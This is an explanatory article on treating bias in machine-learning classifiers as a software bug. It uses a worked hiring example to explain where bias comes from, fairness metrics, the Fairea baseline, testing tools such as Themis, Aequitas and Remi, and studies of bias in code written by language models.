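# Unfairness as a software defect: debugging, repairing and configuring machine-learning systems to reduce bias

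## What a fairness bug is, and how a learned system comes to have one

Banks, employers, courts and hospitals use software to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, bail or extra medical care. Much of that software consists of classifiers, which are programs that put each person into a class, such as "hire" or "not hire", using rules a computer has derived from past cases. Some classifiers treat people differently by sex, race or age, often without anyone intending it. Since about 2017, some software-engineering researchers have treated this behaviour, which they call a fairness bug, much as they would a crash or a wrong total. They try to specify, test for, locate and repair it.

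*Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 100 papers, defines a fairness bug as a flaw in software that produces "a discordance between the existing and required fairness conditions". Whether a program has a fairness bug therefore depends on what was required of it. Suppose a program hires 40% of men and 20% of women. It has a bug if its developers required equal rates, but it may have none if they required only that changing an applicant's sex should never change the decision. If nobody wrote down a requirement, there is nothing to compare the program's behaviour with. Verma and Rubin, in a paper listed in ACM SIGSOFT's *FairWare '18* (2018), the proceedings of a workshop on software fairness, noted more than twenty notions of fairness and no clear agreement on when to apply each one. Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*,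 still found no universal definition.

The idea took shape at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, presented Themis, a tool that runs a program on generated inputs, changes a characteristic such as race, and checks whether the output changes. One of their motivating cases was Amazon's 2016 roll-out of free same-day delivery. The company's software excluded minority neighbourhoods, often while including every surrounding neighbourhood, although it did not explicitly consider race. Politicians and residents complained, and Amazon reversed course within days. The researchers argued that the company would surely have preferred to discover the problem before release.

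A year later, in *Software Fairness*, Brun and Meliou (2018) called for action on the idea. They compared fairness to security, which engineers cannot simply add once a system is finished, and wrote that unfairness can originate in requirements, algorithms, implementation or data. Software can be unfair even without machine learning. Their example is E-Verify, the US government system that employers use to check whether a new employee may work. It rejected naturalised citizens 30 times as often as natural-born ones because of errors in its databases.

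### From past decisions to a classifier

The running example is an invented employer with records of 1,000 past applicants. In these records, 240 of the 600 men (40%) and 80 of the 400 women (20%) are labelled "hire", and the rest are labelled "not hire". "Hire" is the favourable label, the outcome that benefits the person. Sex is the protected attribute, the characteristic that should not affect the decision. Men are the privileged group because they get the favourable outcome more often, and women are the unprivileged group.

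To build a classifier from these records, an engineer chooses the input columns (features), a learning algorithm, and the algorithm's hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training. During training, the algorithm searches for rules that reproduce the labels as accurately as it can. The finished model then applies those rules to new applicants. The labels stand in for who deserved the job, which no one checks, so "accuracy" means agreement with the labels.

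Suppose the records hold one more column, whether the applicant has a degree:

| Applicants | "Hire" | "Not hire" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with a degree | 165 | 135 | 300 |
| Men without | 75 | 225 | 300 |
| Women with a degree | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Women without | 35 | 265 | 300 |

The engineer picks a decision tree, a model made of a series of yes-or-no questions, and sets its maximum depth to one, which allows a single question. The most informative question is whether someone has a degree, because 210 of the 400 graduates are labelled "hire", against 110 of the 600 others. Each branch predicts the more common label among its members, so the tree predicts "hire" for every graduate and for no one else. Its predictions match 700 of the 1,000 labels, and it predicts "hire" for 50% of the men and 25% of the women.

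With a maximum depth of two, the tree can split on sex as well. Among graduates, 55% of men and 45% of women have the label "hire", so the commoner label now differs by sex, and the tree hires every male graduate and no woman at all. Agreement goes up to 710 labels. The gap between the sexes, 20 points in the records, is 25 points under the shallow tree and 50 under the deeper one. (Other data could reverse the order; depth is not unfair in itself.)

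Real models do this too. In *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020) trained four kinds of model on Adult, a set of US census records in which women had the favourable label, a high income, at 0.36 times the rate of men. The ratio was even lower in the predictions of all four. A fairness bug can therefore start in the settings, which Chen and colleagues list in their survey alongside poor data processing and the choice of algorithm.

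### Where the bias comes from

The employer's 20-point gap existed before any training, and the four counts are not enough to identify its cause. The managers who labelled the records may have turned down 80 women they should have hired, in which case correcting those labels would raise the women's rate to 160 in 400, the same as the men's. Or perhaps the firm threw away the files of 600 other rejected men, in which case the true rate for men was 240 in 1,200, the same as the women's. Or the two groups of applicants may have differed in qualifications. All three histories would produce the same table, but they call for different repairs.

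Chakraborty, Majumder and Menzies (2021), in *Bias in Machine Learning Software*, propose that the root causes of bias are earlier decisions about which data to collect and how to label them. Researchers call bias from the collection of data selection bias, and bias from their labelling label bias. *Towards Fair Machine Learning Software* (2023) illustrates selection bias with Street Bump, a City of Boston project that crowdsourced data on potholes. A program using these data could wrongly rate roads as worse in richer neighbourhoods. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, use crime data to illustrate label bias. Police patrol and arrest more in poorer neighbourhoods, so a label such as "reoffended" partly reflects where police patrol and make arrests.

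Ceccon and colleagues found that biased labels, combined with features that reveal group membership, could make a model far more unfair than missing records could. Having too few records, of women or dark-skinned faces for example, is a popular explanation for unfairness, but it mattered less in their experiment than the literature usually holds. Using seven datasets, they removed up to all of the disadvantaged group's training records, flipped some of its favourable labels to unfavourable, and varied how strongly the other features predicted group membership. They then scored each model on unaltered test data. Besse and colleagues had seen something similar on the Adult dataset, where training on equal numbers of men and women barely changed the disparity. The experiment by Ceccon and colleagues treats the original labels as correct, which an employer with biased records cannot safely assume.

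Those revealing features are proxies, meaning unprotected features that carry information about a protected attribute. Because of them, the obvious repair, deleting the protected attribute, often removes less bias than expected. Deleting sex from the employer's records removes the deeper tree's second question and shrinks the gap from 50 points to 25. The remaining gap persists because half the men but only a quarter of the women have degrees. Adding a column that nearly identifies sex, such as membership of a women's sports club, could bring back much of the 25 points that the deletion removed.

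Tests on real data support this. When Besse and colleagues deleted gender from the Adult dataset, the disparity and accuracy of their models barely changed. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) reports the same deletion in four policy settings. It improved fairness somewhat in school crowdfunding and student outcomes, had no effect in housing safety, and made models for inmates' mental health slightly less fair. Deletion can reduce fairness because information about group membership sometimes helps a model predict better for the group's members.

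Deleting the proxies as well is difficult. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023) removed the features most correlated with the protected ones, but a classifier could still predict the protected attribute from the rest. The removal generally narrowed the gap between groups and reduced performance somewhat. It can also be unclear which features count as proxies. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a correction on Adult that neutralised the explicit proxies but left "merit" features such as education and hours worked unchanged. The ratio of women's favourable rate to men's rose from 0.078 to 0.449, still well below the 0.80 threshold in a US rule of thumb, because the merit features accounted for the rest of the disparity.

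Leaving out protected attributes does not reliably prevent discrimination when the data is text, any more than when it is a table. In tests reported in *PopResume* (2026), the scores from AI résumé screeners showed direct discrimination in 49 of 80 cases, even though the résumés did not state the protected attributes. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization* (2026) reports that gender can be recovered from German résumés written by language models, even after anonymisation and gender-neutral rewording.

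### Groups, individuals and counterfactual pairs

Group fairness compares the privileged and unprivileged groups as wholes, for example by requiring equal hiring rates. Individual fairness requires similar decisions for similar people. *Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single decision cannot violate individual fairness, because a violation is a difference between the decisions two similar people get. Tests therefore usually use a counterfactual pair: a person's record and a copy with a different value for the protected attribute.

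Under the deeper of the employer's two trees, changing the sex of any graduate flips the decision, which makes 400 unfair pairs out of 1,000. Under the shallow tree no decision flips, but the firm still hires men at twice the rate of women. Besse and colleagues ran this kind of flip test on the Adult dataset and detected no discrimination, although the gap between men and women remained.

The test's result depends on how the tester makes the copy. A bare flip changes only the protected attribute. A fuller version also changes whatever depends on that attribute. In an example from Akash and colleagues, changing a married man's sex also means changing "husband" to "wife". They also study a small hiring program that takes two inputs, college rank (lower is better) and years of experience. It hires anyone ranked 5 or better, or whose experience minus rank exceeds −5. Ethnicity is not an input,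 so a bare flip never changes the decision. In the simulated population, however, belonging to one ethnic group adds 5 to a person's rank. An applicant with rank 16 and 13 years' experience scores −3 and gets the job, while the copy from the other group has rank 21, scores −8 and does not. Out of 30,000 such pairs, 2,250 received different decisions. The fuller test requires knowing what causes what, which the tester knew here because the data were simulated but can seldom learn from real personnel files.

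Group and individual requirements can also conflict. To hire women at the shallow tree's 50% rate for men, the employer would have to hire 100 women without degrees while rejecting every man without one. Brun and Meliou note that when race and income are correlated, a lender cannot both give loans to equal shares of each race and treat applicants who differ only in race alike, except in a degenerate way such as lending to nobody. Meeting the group requirement alone also does not show that a system is fair. In an example from Galhotra and colleagues, a bank lends to a random 30% of one race and to the 30% of another with the most savings, so the rates match even though savings affect the decision for only one race.

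Accuracy is a further goal, and it often conflicts with fairness. The deeper tree is 71% accurate with a 50-point gap, the shallow one is 70% accurate with a 25-point gap, and a rule that rejects everybody is 68% accurate with no gap. These three form a Pareto front, the set of solutions that cannot be improved on one goal without getting worse on another. A rule that hired every man and no woman would not be on the front, because its 56% accuracy and 100-point gap are worse than those of all three. Finding the front is a technical problem, but choosing a point on it requires deciding how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap, and whether closing the gap by hiring no one has any value.

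### The five datasets that researchers keep using

Most of the evidence on repairs comes from a handful of public datasets. The sizes below are from *MAAT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a paper on the repair method of that name.

| Dataset | Task: predict whether a person... | Protected attributes | Favourable label | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | earns over $50,000 a year | sex, race | over $50,000 | 45,222 |
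| Compas | will reoffend within two years | sex, race | no reoffence | 6,167 |
| German | is a good or bad credit risk | sex | good credit | 1,000 |
| Bank | will subscribe to a term deposit | age | subscribes | 30,488 |
| Mep | will make high use of health care | race | high use | 15,830 |

Other papers report different dataset sizes, mostly because they count records before cleaning. Chakraborty and colleagues, for example, list 48,842 records for Adult, 7,214 for Compas and 45,211 for Bank. The label "favourable" is debatable for some outcomes, since a term deposit arguably benefits the bank at least as much as the customer.

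Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, counted how often researchers use each dataset. Of 324 papers with experiments, 77% used Adult and 51% Compas, followed by German (30%), Bank (12%) and Mep (4%). Nine in ten papers used four datasets or fewer. This is a narrow base, and both Adult and Compas have drawn criticism. Adult comes from the 1994 US census, and later work showed that a model's apparent fairness depends on the income threshold chosen. Critics of Compas object to treating criminal-justice data as a generic benchmark, detached from how courts work.

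### The debugging cycle

Engineers fix a fairness bug in the same cycle as other bugs. Someone specifies the requirement, for instance that the employer's hiring rates for men and women may differ by at most five points. An engineer then tests the model on records it has not seen. If the model fails to meet the requirement, the engineer finds the cause (in the shallow tree, the question about degrees), repairs it, and tests again. The retest has to check for other biases too, because a repair can make them worse. Brun and Meliou cite a case in which forbidding a decision tree to discriminate by gender significantly increased its discrimination by race. Soremekun, Papadakis and colleagues (2022), in *Software Fairness*, surveyed 164 publications and found that most of the work was on testing and mitigation, and little was on specifying requirements, which determine what counts as a bug.

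An engineer can repair a biased model at three stages. Before training, the engineer can change the data by correcting labels or rebalancing the groups. During training, the engineer can set the algorithm to optimize for a small gap between groups as well as for accuracy. After training, the engineer can edit the model or adjust its decisions. Among the 341 publications that Hort and colleagues collected, 123 worked on the data, 212 on the training and 56 on the trained model, with 70 combining approaches. In practice, the choice often depends on what the engineer has access to. A firm that has bought a finished classifier without its training data can intervene only after training.

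## How a repair is scored

An engineer retesting a repaired model needs to measure both the gap between groups and the accuracy. Suppose the employer replaces its decision trees with a model that uses more columns, and tries it on the 1,000 records. A proper test would use records held back from training. Applicants count as "qualified" below if they are labeled "hire".

| Applicants | Hired | Rejected | Share hired |
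|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified men | 192 | 48 | 80% |
| Unqualified men | 72 | 288 | 20% |
| Qualified women | 48 | 32 | 60% |
| Unqualified women | 32 | 288 | 10% |

The model hires 240 qualified applicants and rejects 576 unqualified ones, so 816 of its 1,000 decisions match the labels, an accuracy of 81.6%.

### Three measures of the gap

In the formulas below, A is 1 for men and 0 for women, Y is 1 for qualified applicants and 0 for the rest, and Ŷ is 1 if the model hires the person. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) is the share of men the model hires.

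Statistical parity difference (SPD) is the gap in hiring rates:

SPD = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0)

The model hires 264 of the 600 men (44%) and 80 of the 400 women (20%), so SPD is 0.24. This calculation does not use the labels.

Equal opportunity difference (EOD) looks only at qualified people. It is the gap in true positive rates:

EOD = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1)

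Here the gap in true positive rates is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. Average odds difference (AOD) also includes the false positive rate, which is the share of unqualified people whom the model hires. The gap in that rate is 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10, so the AOD is the average of 0.20 and 0.10, or 0.15. Many papers subtract in the opposite order and then drop the sign, so 0 is the fairest score and a larger score means more bias.

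The choice of measure can change which group appears worse off. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, add a fourth measure, the error rate difference, which compares how often the model is wrong about each group. The employer's model is wrong about 20% of the men and 16% of the women. By that measure women fare slightly better, even though the model selects them at less than half the men's rate.

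Researchers also calculate AOD in two ways. The MAAT paper by Chen and colleagues takes the absolute value of each gap and then averages them. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), which has the same first author, averages the gaps first and then takes the absolute value. Both formulas give 0.15 for the employer's model because both gaps favour men, but they give different results when the gaps have opposite signs.

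Suppose the employer hires 96 more women, all of them unqualified, and changes nothing else. The false positive rate for women rises to 40%, twice the rate for men, while the true positive rates stay at 80% for men and 60% for women. Averaging the absolute gaps gives an AOD of 0.20, worse than before. Averaging the signed gaps gives 0, because +0.20 and −0.20 cancel. SPD is also 0, since the firm now hires 44% of each sex, even though a qualified woman is still less likely to be hired than a qualified man.

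AIF360, IBM's open-source fairness toolkit, contains both versions. Its "average odds difference" function lets the gaps cancel, while its "average odds error" function does not. Developers of Fairlearn, a rival toolkit, came across the discrepancy in a code-review thread, *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio*. One was "very surprised" that the gaps could cancel, since the reason for looking at the two rates separately is to see both. Another generally advised people to report the two rates separately. Anyone comparing AOD scores across papers has to check which formula each paper used.

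### Why a smaller gap proves little by itself

The rule that rejects everybody has an SPD, an EOD and an AOD of 0, and it is 68% accurate on the employer's records. On the Bank dataset, a program that predicts that no client will subscribe to a deposit also treats every age group alike, and it is right 87.3% of the time.

A real repair can have a milder form of the same problem. If retraining makes a model worse at telling applicants apart, its decisions about men and women may also become more alike. The MAAT paper by Chen and colleagues points out that earlier evaluations often measured changes in fairness and accuracy separately. Readers could not tell whether a method had made a model fairer or had only made it worse.

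### Fairea's baseline

*Fairea* (Hort, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmarking tool that deliberately corrupts a model's decisions and measures how much bias this removes. A repair that loses the same amount of accuracy should remove more bias than that.

The tool picks 10% of the original model's decisions at random and replaces each with the majority class, the more common label in the data. It then does the same with 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%. For the employer, the majority class is "not hire". Replacing half the decisions leaves about 132 men (22%) and 40 women (10%) with jobs, so SPD halves to 0.12. The untouched half is still 81.6% accurate and the replaced half 68%, which makes 74.8% overall. Replacing every decision gives an SPD of 0 and an accuracy of 68%.

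Replacing a fraction p of the decisions gives an SPD of 0.24 × (1 − p) and an accuracy of 81.6 − 13.6p per cent. On a chart of accuracy against SPD, these points form a straight line called the trade-off baseline. Because the replacements are random, a single run will deviate from the line. Chen and colleagues, who used Fairea in their comprehensive study, trained each original model 50 times, repeated every level of replacement 50 times, and averaged the results.

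Fairea then places each repair in one of five regions of the chart. The repairs below are invented, and each starts from the employer's original model, which has an SPD of 0.24 and an accuracy of 81.6%.

| What the repair changes | SPD | Accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hires 24 more women, 16 of them qualified | 0.18 | 82.4% | Win-win: less bias, more accuracy |
| Hires 48 more women, 20 of them qualified | 0.12 | 80.8% | Good: less bias, less accuracy, above the baseline |
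| Hires 16 more women, 8 of them qualified, and swaps 30 qualified men for 30 unqualified men | 0.20 | 75.6% | Poor: less bias, less accuracy, below the baseline |
| Hires 36 more men, 24 of them qualified | 0.30 | 82.8% | Inverted: more bias, more accuracy |
| Rejects 16 of the women it had hired, 12 of them qualified | 0.28 | 80.8% | Lose-lose: more bias, less accuracy |

Only the second and third repairs have to be compared with the baseline. At an SPD of 0.12, the baseline's accuracy is 74.8%, and the second repair is six percentage points more accurate. At an SPD of 0.20, the baseline's accuracy is 79.3%, and the third repair is almost four points less accurate. Instead of using the third repair, the employer could have achieved the same reduction in bias with less loss of accuracy by overwriting one decision in six at random.

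Fairea ranks the repairs that beat the baseline by the size of an area, and a larger area means a better trade-off. The area is enclosed by the baseline, a vertical line from the repair's point down to the baseline and a horizontal line from the point across to it. For the second repair, the vertical line is six points of accuracy long, and the horizontal line runs from an SPD of 0.12 to 0.226, the baseline's SPD at 80.8% accuracy. A repair with an SPD of 0.06 and an accuracy of 77.4% would also be six points above the baseline and have the same area, so the employer would still have to decide whether the extra cut in SPD is worth 3.4 points of accuracy.

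The majority class is the hardest replacement to beat. Overwriting every decision with "hire" would also bring SPD to 0, but with an accuracy of 32%, and coin flips would manage about 50%. (On the German dataset the majority class is the favourable one, so full replacement gives everybody good credit.)

Fairea's original study covered only two pairings, SPD with accuracy and AOD with accuracy. Accuracy is a weak measure when one label is much more common than the other, as on Bank, so Chen and colleagues extended the method to others, including the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

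MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of correct hires and correct rejections, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong hires and wrong rejections. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The employer's model, with 240 correct hires, 576 correct rejections, 104 wrong hires and 80 wrong rejections, scores 0.59. Rejecting everyone would be correct for 68% of applicants, but it makes the formula 0 divided by 0, which by convention counts as 0.

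Fairea does not work with some performance measures. For example, the employer's model rejects 84.7% of unqualified applicants, while a model that rejects everybody rejects 100% of them. On this measure, overwriting decisions with rejections improves both performance and fairness, so there is no trade-off to serve as a baseline. Chen and colleagues therefore limited themselves to five performance measures that cover both classes, and paired each with four fairness measures, for twenty combinations.

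### What Fairea found in 2021

Hort and colleagues used the tool to test 12 widely studied repair methods. According to the replication package on GitHub, maxhort's *Fairea*, they applied the methods that work before or after training to three standard kinds of classifier (logistic regression, decision trees and support vector machines) and repeated each test on 50 different splits of the data. They separately tested two methods that work during training, using several values of the setting that controls how strongly the method counteracts bias.

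The methods performed poorly in 49% of cases, which the researchers called surprising. In 34% of cases the repair reduced accuracy and increased bias, so the user would have done better to leave the model alone. In another 15% the trade-off was worse than the baseline of overwriting decisions at random. The remaining 51% is an upper limit on the share of successes, because it includes any inverted cases, in which bias grew.

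These results are from 2021 and cover two fairness measures and the methods and simple classifiers of that time. Later comparisons have tried newer methods and more measures, but Fairea's baseline is still in use. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) scores its own method by how often it beats that baseline.

### What beating the baseline leaves open

Fairea's baseline is easy to beat. The employer who hired 96 more unqualified women reached an SPD of 0 with an accuracy of 72%. The baseline accuracy at that SPD is 68%, so Fairea rates the change "good", even though every added hire was wrong according to the labels. If the employer uses AOD instead and averages the absolute gaps, the same change is rated "lose-lose", because AOD rises from 0.15 to 0.20 while accuracy falls. With the signed version of AOD, the rating is "good" again.

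The accuracy loss a repair has to beat depends on the dataset. If a model is 90% accurate on Bank, replacing all its decisions with the majority class lowers accuracy by only 2.7 points, so a repair must lose very little accuracy to do better. On Compas the majority class makes up 54.5% of the labels, so a model with 67% accuracy would lose 12.5 points, and a mediocre repair can look good far more easily.

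Adjusting the original model's decisions separately for men and women gives a much stronger comparison than Fairea's baseline. Suppose the employer cancels 7 in every 32 of the model's job offers to men, chosen at random, and hires 1 in 16 of the women the model rejected, also chosen at random. Both sexes then have a true positive rate of 62.5% and a false positive rate of 15.6%. EOD and AOD are both 0, and accuracy is 77.4%, against 68% for Fairea's baseline. A new method that closed both gaps at 70% accuracy would beat Fairea's baseline but would be 7.4 percentage points less accurate than this simple correction. The correction does require the employer to use each applicant's sex when deciding.

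*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) supports that kind of comparison with results from more than 11,000 trained models on six datasets. In every task, adjusting the decisions of the most accurate model was enough to reach any Pareto-optimal trade-off between accuracy and equal error rates. The finding does not cover SPD, but it suggests that beating random overwriting is weak evidence for a complicated new method.

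A repair's position on the chart also doesn't show whose decisions changed. The "good" repair in the table hires 48 more women. A different repair could instead reject 72 men who would otherwise be hired, 40 of them qualified. Both would have an SPD of 0.12 and an accuracy of 80.8%, so Fairea would score them identically, although the second hires no additional women. *When mitigating bias is unfair* (2023) asks how differently models with the same accuracy and group fairness can behave. The two repairs also hire different numbers of people, 392 and 272, which matters to a firm with a fixed number of vacancies. *Reranking individuals* (2024) argues that comparing methods by accuracy can mislead for this reason, among others.

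Biased labels also distort the accuracy half of the score. Of the 48 women the "good" repair adds, 28 are labelled "not hire". If those 28 were among the 80 women whom the managers should have hired, as in one possible history of these records, all 48 decisions were right. Fairea would still record a 0.8-point loss in accuracy.

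## Finding and locating unfair decisions by testing

An ordinary software test compares a program's output with a known correct answer, which testers call an oracle. The employer has no such answer for its applicants, because the labels only record what managers decided. Counterfactual pairs don't require one, because the tester compares the program's decisions on a record and its altered copy. If the employer's deeper tree rejects a woman with a degree but hires a man with an otherwise identical record, it breaks the requirement that sex should not affect the decision, whichever decision was right.

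### Estimating how often decisions flip

Themis, the tool that Galhotra and colleagues built, uses this check to estimate a rate. The user supplies the program, a list of the values each column can take, a confidence level and an acceptable margin of error. Themis needs no access to the source code. It draws a random record, with every value of a column equally likely, and runs the program on that record and on copies with every other value of the protected attribute. If any copy gets a different decision, the record counts as a flip. After a minimum number of records, Themis starts computing its margin of error:

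error = z × √(p(1 − p) / r)

Here p is the share of flips so far, r is the number of records drawn, and z depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95%). Themis stops once the error falls below the user's margin. If half of all decisions flip, 385 records are enough for a margin of five percentage points, while a margin of one point takes about 9,600.

On the employer's deeper tree, Themis would estimate a flip rate of about 50%, because only graduates' decisions flip and half of the random records describe graduates. Among the firm's real applicants the rate is 40%, since 400 of the 1,000 are graduates. Themis can also compute this rate if the user supplies the real records. Real records show how the program treats current applicants, while random ones can expose unfair treatment of people who have not applied yet.

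Themis can also search for the attributes, or combinations of attributes, that affect decisions. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of columns, but many don't need testing. If changing sex alone flips 10% of decisions, allowing race to change as well must flip at least 10%. Skipping such combinations made the test suites 100 to 1,000 times smaller on average. Galhotra and colleagues ran Themis on 20 programs that make financial decisions, 12 of which came from research on avoiding discrimination. Some of those 12 still discriminated, in the worst case against 98% of the inputs in one part of the input space.

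### Searching near a first unfair decision

Random sampling works well for estimating a rate, but it collects examples slowly when flips are rare. Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018), in *Automated Directed Fairness Testing*, presented Aequitas, a tool that starts with random sampling and then searches around each flip it finds. Models usually give similar outputs for similar inputs, so the neighbours of an unfair pair are likely to be unfair too. Aequitas raises or lowers an unprotected feature by one, tests the new record with every value of the protected attribute, and continues the search from that record. Its most elaborate version gradually learns to choose the features and directions that have produced flips more often. For example, if lowering the hours worked keeps exposing unfair pairs, Aequitas lowers the hours more often.

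Udeshi and colleagues tested six classifiers trained on US census data to predict income, with gender as the protected attribute. One of them, Fair SVM, came from earlier research on fair classifiers.

| Classifier | Unfair inputs found by random testing | Unfair inputs found by Aequitas | Flip rate before retraining | Flip rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair SVM | 3.5% | 70.3% | 3.86% | 2.89% |
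| Support vector machine | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.33% | 0.12% |
| Neural network | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0.39% | 0.28% |
| Random forest | 8.3% | 35.0% | 8.84% | 6.68% |
| Decision tree | 0.5% | 6.7% | 0.48% | 0.03% |
| Forest and tree combined | 8.2% | 37.9% | 7.73% | 6.06% |

The first two columns of percentages show the share of generated inputs that were unfair. The 70% for Fair SVM therefore measures how well the search targeted unfair regions. The model's flip rate, which Aequitas estimates separately using random inputs, was about 4%.

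The last column shows the effect of a repair. Aequitas adds some of the unfair inputs to the training data, retrains the model and estimates the flip rate again. It starts with a batch equal to 1–2% of the original data, because adding every unfair input at once would swamp the real records with artificial ones. It then roughly doubles the batch each round and stops when the flip rate no longer falls. On average, retraining cut the flip rate by 43%.

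This repair has two weaknesses. The artificial people have no true labels, whereas other methods train on counterfactual copies of real people, who do have them. Udeshi and colleagues suggest having several classifiers vote on the labels but treat labelling as a separate problem. They also report no accuracy figures for the retrained models, so the results cannot be compared with Fairea's baseline.

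If the tester has access to the internals of a neural network, the search can use the network's gradient, which measures how much a small change in each input would change the output. Tools such as ADF and EIDIG use gradients to move towards inputs whose decisions are likely to flip. A firm that has bought a finished classifier may not have this access.

### From unfair pairs to rules

Thousands of unfair pairs prove that a bug exists, but not where it is. Udeshi and colleagues acknowledged that Aequitas could not locate the cause. Akash and colleagues' tool, Remi, looks for rules that describe which people get unfair decisions.

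Remi makes a counterfactual copy of each record, changing the protected attribute and any features known to depend on it. It runs the program on both records and labels the pair "fair" if the decisions agree and "unfair" if they differ. It then trains a decision tree to predict these labels. For the employer, this tree would separate people whose decision changes between the two records from people whose decision stays the same, whereas an ordinary tree would separate people to hire from people to reject. Each path through the tree that ends in "unfair" becomes a rule.

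For the employer's deeper tree, Remi would label the 400 graduates' pairs unfair and the other 600 pairs fair. One question separates the two groups, so the only rule would be "has a degree". The employer could then use this rule as a guardrail, a check that runs before the program decides. Remi's guardrails either send cases that match the rule to a person or relabel them so that both members of a pair get the same decision. Sending all the graduates to a person would leave no flips among the automatic decisions, but also no automatic hires, because the deeper tree never hires anyone without a degree. The reviewers might be the managers whose past decisions produced the biased labels.

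The simulated hiring program described earlier, in which belonging to one ethnic group adds 5 to an applicant's college rank, is a harder case. Its 30,000 pairs included 2,250 unfair ones, and the tree produced 97 rules that covered 98% of the unfair pairs. One rule covered 301 of them, more than any other. It applies to applicants with a college rank between 14.6 and 17.25 and about 12 to 15 years of experience, whose copies have a rank between about 18 and 23. The applicant from the earlier example, with rank 16, 13 years' experience and a copy ranked 21, fits this rule.

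The underlying pattern is much simpler than 97 rules. For an applicant from the favoured group with a rank above 5, the decision flips if the years of experience equal the rank or fall short of it by less than five. At rank 16, that means more than 11 and at most 16 years. On a chart of rank against experience, these applicants form a diagonal strip. Each question in the tree concerns only one column, so the tree has to cover the strip with many rectangles.

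Using the rules as guardrails left 2 of the 2,250 unfair decisions. The guardrails also blocked 2,670 decisions that would not have flipped, so more than half of the blocked decisions were fair. A person would still have to decide all the blocked cases, and could decide unfairly. Retraining did not help here, as a new decision tree trained on the counterfactual data produced 2,430 unfair cases.

Akash and colleagues tried Remi on six programs whose logic they could read, and report that it located the cause of the discrimination in five of them (83%). In a program that predicts reoffending, a single rule (aged 20 or younger, with at most three prior offences) covered all 206 people whose result changed with their sex. Another of the programs, a supposedly repaired version of a hiring algorithm, still had 582 unfair cases, down from 968 in the original. Remi did worst on a scoring program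 with a random element, where its rules covered only about half of the unfair cases.

### Guardrails compared with retraining

The researchers also tested 20 neural networks trained on the Adult and Bank datasets. They could not check the rules for these networks against known logic, so they measured how many unfair decisions the guardrails removed. The guardrails removed roughly 40% to 70% of the unfair cases found by Themis. Retraining on the same cases increased the number of unfair decisions in 15 of the 20 networks. In one Adult network, retraining raised the number from 7,173 to 7,571, while guardrails lowered it to 4,111 but also blocked 1,323 fair decisions.

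The results also depended on the tool that supplied the unfair cases. With two other search tools, ExpGA and LIMI, guardrails removed 71% to 95% of the unfair decisions in the Adult networks, while the effect of retraining ranged from a 50% increase in unfair decisions to an 85% reduction. The network with the 85% reduction had an F1 score of 0.00. It correctly identified almost no high earners, which is the main reason its unfair decisions fell.

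This comparison favours guardrails, because a decision the system declines to make cannot count as unfair, while a retrained model has to decide every case. A guardrail that referred every case to a human reviewer would score perfectly. The number of fair decisions blocked therefore matters as much as the reduction in unfair ones, as does whether the firm has enough reviewers. A guardrail's rules also cover only the regions where the search found flips, and Akash and colleagues warn that finding no flips does not show that a model is fair.

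### When a language model writes the program

Developers now use language models to write code, including code that makes decisions about people. A fairness bug in such code can be a line that explicitly uses a protected attribute. *Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a function written by GPT-4 that rated candidates aged 30 to 50 as more employable.

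Their method is a flip test for generated code. They gave five models 334 coding tasks about income, employment and health insurance, with a list of attributes each function could use, including age, race and gender. Their tool extracts each function's inputs and the values in its code, such as an age limit of 30. It then runs the function on combinations of these values that differ in only one protected attribute. Two people inspect any function that will not run. The bias score is the share of functions whose output changes.

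The scores are now dated, because the five models tested were from 2023. Depending on the model, between 13% and 49% of the functions treated genders differently. For GPT-4 the figure was 39%, and when it attempted each task five times, it wrote at least one such function for 75% of the tasks. Asking GPT-4 to avoid bias cut its overall score, which covers all the protected attributes, from 60% to 36%. Showing it the failed tests and asking for corrections cut the score to 10%. Huang and colleagues defined protected attributes broadly, including education and occupation, so a hiring function that rewards a degree counts as biased in the overall scores.

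Newer studies still find bias in generated code. Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, tested four models on 343 tasks, and up to 61% of the code that ran was biased. In their example, a function for selecting journalists accepts people with a journalism degree unless they are transgender. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, tested nine models on hiring, college admission and medical treatment. Without running the code, they looked for lines that add or subtract points for a protected attribute. On average, 64% of programs were biased when the models answered directly and 40% when they reasoned first. The models they name are open ones with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so these rates may not hold for the leading commercial models of late 2026.

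The two studies' results on reasoning conflict. Rabbi and colleagues found that asking a model to think step by step increased bias, as did telling it to adopt a fairness-minded persona. Their tasks and test differed from those of Sun and colleagues, so it is hard to say which result is more general. Neither study supports relying on a reasoning prompt alone, and Sun and colleagues also found that reasoning lowered their code-quality score from 0.72 to 0.59.

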